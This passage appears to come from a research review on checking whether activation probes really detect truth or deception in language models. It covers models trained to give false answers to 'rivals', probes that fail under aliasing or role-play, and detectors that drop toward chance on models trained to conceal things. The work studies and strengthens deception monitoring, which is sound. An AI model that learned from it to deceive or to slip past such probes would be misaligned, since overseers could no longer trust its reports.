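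With an ally, the true value and the answer the task prescribes are always the same, so training a probe to detect one is the same calculation as training it to detect the other. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival, the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the true value and the prescribed answer add up to one.

The table compares probes trained only on conversations with allies to probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals. It gives their AUROC at the last layer for the true value in new conversations with rivals. The models in every row but the last learned to play the game through rewards, while the model in the last row only received instructions.

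| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, three training runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adjusted training settings | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The mixed probe could still read the true value from the same activations, so an AUROC of 0.006 doesn't show that Gemma hid or lost the truth when it learned to deceive. In the third and fourth rows, the models gave every rival the same value regardless of the truth, yet the ally-only probes still ranked most cases correctly. Aliasing thus leaves a probe's meaning undetermined, but we can't predict from aliasing alone how the probe will behave elsewhere.

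The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The mixed probes were trained on about 700 examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, while the others were trained on 350. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal amounts of data. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of that value rather than a judgement.

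To test whether the probe was just reading a copy of the value, Jayabahu made an instructed Gemma model work out the value by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe wasn't just reading a copy, but this model deceived rivals less reliably.

A label-free search could use the same contrast. Changing "ally" to "rival" reverses the prescribed answer without changing the secret value, so penalizing changes in the probe's score would rule out a probe for the prescribed answer. The study did not test this.

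### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher who compares several prompts can train a new probe for each or keep one probe fixed. Jayabahu compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 instructions about how to treat rivals. Probes trained on the ally conversations for each instruction had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival conversations. A probe trained with one reference instruction and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14.

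For one instruction, both probes classified every held-out conversation with allies correctly, but on conversations with rivals the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe had 0.986. The model and the test conversations were identical, so the difference must come from the probes. Validating on more conversations with allies could not have revealed this difference.

Freezing isn't always better, however. When Jayabahu applied frozen probes for the stated value to the task where the model had to infer the value, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether one direction keeps its meaning, while a refitted probe tests whether the information is readable, so comparisons of templates, speakers or models should report both.

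### Testing the probe against its rivals

The simplest check is to plant a feature unrelated to truth, such as the random words "Banana" and "Shed", and test whether the probe tracks it. In the 19,200-text design, the researcher would randomly assign one of these words to each claim and keep it in all 96 versions, so that it stays constant as the claim's topic does. Inserting "not" rules out a probe that labels every "Banana" claim true. But a probe that tracks the combination of the planted word, polarity and answer word would pass every transformation in the design, so the researcher would score the probe against that combination. Farquhar and colleagues scored their probes against both the planted feature and the right answers. Scores on the right answers alone would not have distinguished a probe that had learned the planted feature from one that had learned nothing.

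A researcher can also test a probe on texts that look like they have the property it is supposed to detect but don't. *Position* (2026) applies deception probes to honest texts that resemble deception, such as sarcasm and recitation, and finds that the probes often wrongly flag them as deceptive.

Researchers can score a probe against the factors in the design without truth labels, because they know the polarity, template and speaker of every text. Combinations of factors, such as topic, polarity and answer word together, also need scores, because a probe can follow a combination while scoring 0.5 on each factor alone.

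When a property usually agrees with truth, the most informative cases are those where the two disagree. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters whether they believed their own answers to mathematics and film questions. Grouping the answers by whether they were correct and whether the model believed them gives four groups, with average activations A to D.

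| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

If the model always judged its answers correctly, only A and D would occur, and the direction A − D would mix correctness with self-judgement. With all four groups, Lu could separate them:

- Self-judgement: ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]
- Correctness: ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

Each difference changes one property and holds the other fixed, and the two directions add up to A − D. Lu estimated both directions on one subject and tested them on the other, using only the cases where correctness and self-judgement disagreed. The self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement with AUCs from 0.572 to 0.928, but the correctness direction predicted correctness with AUCs from 0.167 to 0.441, which is worse than guessing.

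Even directions estimated from correctness labels alone tended to rank wrong answers that the model accepted above right answers that it rejected. These directions might track what the model believes, but acceptance could also reflect commitment to an answer or how fluent the answer sounds. The analysis covers only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so it doesn't show how often acceptance and correctness conflict in general.

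### Starting weights and competing directions

Researchers using CCS should report the result of every random start, not just the best or the average. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS 30 times on science questions with activations from the final full stop. The median accuracy was 93%, but the lowest was 48%. Without labels, a researcher can still measure how often the runs give the same answers. If the runs fall into two groups, the probes have probably found two different features.

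Schouten and Bloem also developed a version of CCS without random starts. It ranks directions by how strongly the two halves of each pair vary in opposite ways, and gives each direction a number called an eigenvalue. One eigenvalue far above the rest suggests that the pairs isolate a single feature.

On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. The texts at the extremes of the top direction showed that it tracked whether an event was pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, while the median CCS probe reached 55%. Reading the most extreme texts is an easy way to check what a direction tracks, and it requires no labels.

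Their method also shows the benefit of varying factors independently. When they paired each city with a right and a wrong country, with and without "not", the method found separate directions for the truth of the statement, the truth of the claim without "not", and polarity.

### Holding out transformations and checking sentences

Testing a probe on new claims in familiar templates is weak evidence of how it will do on new templates, so the researcher should keep some transformations out of training. In the 19,200-text design, 150 claims in two wordings and three templates give 7,200 training texts. The other 50 claims, in the third wording and fourth template, give 400 test texts. In Jayabahu's inference task, a mixed probe trained on two templates had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on two others from layer 28 onwards.

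Bao and colleagues held out negation, training on affirmative statements and testing on negated ones about the same facts. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. That is enough to show a direction hasn't reversed, but a probe that scored 0.55 would be of little use.

A control edit helps show why a transformation has an effect. The "ttt" control did this for negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used control prompts with the same number of tokens as its real instruction, so length alone couldn't explain the difference.

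Finally, people should read a sample of the transformed sentences to look for changed truth values. They can judge whether two sentences are equivalent without knowing whether either is true. If 100 randomly chosen rewordings contain no errors, the error rate is probably below 3%, since a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Each wording needs its own sample, because a badly written pattern can cause errors in one wording but not the others.

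### What a pass leaves open

These checks can detect only the features that somebody thought to test for. On Gemma 4, for example, one probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for rival features but still failed when the model played a character. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in the applications that matter most, where nobody has the right answers.

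A probe that passes a test on one kind of lie may fail on another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities. On models prompted to lie, the three detectors had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On 13 models trained to conceal something, the figures fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

Cooney and colleagues also point out that showing a model is lying is circular, because the researcher must first show that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. In their test, the hidden belief appeared in the models' written reasoning, so the test covers only beliefs that can be detected in at least one way. A consistency-based probe has the same limit, because nobody can confirm that it finds beliefs that leave no other trace.

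### The cost of too many invariances

Adding more transformations isn't always safer, because the penalties for wrongly matched pairs add up. If each of five relations is wrong for 3% of pairs, a perfect truth probe has a total penalty of 0.15, while a topic feature that obeys all five has none.

Adding templates can also make truth stand out less, if the model represents it along a different direction in each template. If these directions are orthogonal, pooling two templates halves the variance along each truth direction, and pooling four cuts it to a quarter. A rival feature with the same direction in every template keeps its full variance.

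VINC-S lets the researcher limit the damage from a doubtful relation by reducing its weight, but choosing the weights by accuracy requires labels. It is better to include a transformation only if it rules out a feature that the data are likely to contain. The researcher can then leave out one relation at a time, retrain the probe, and read the claims whose answers change.
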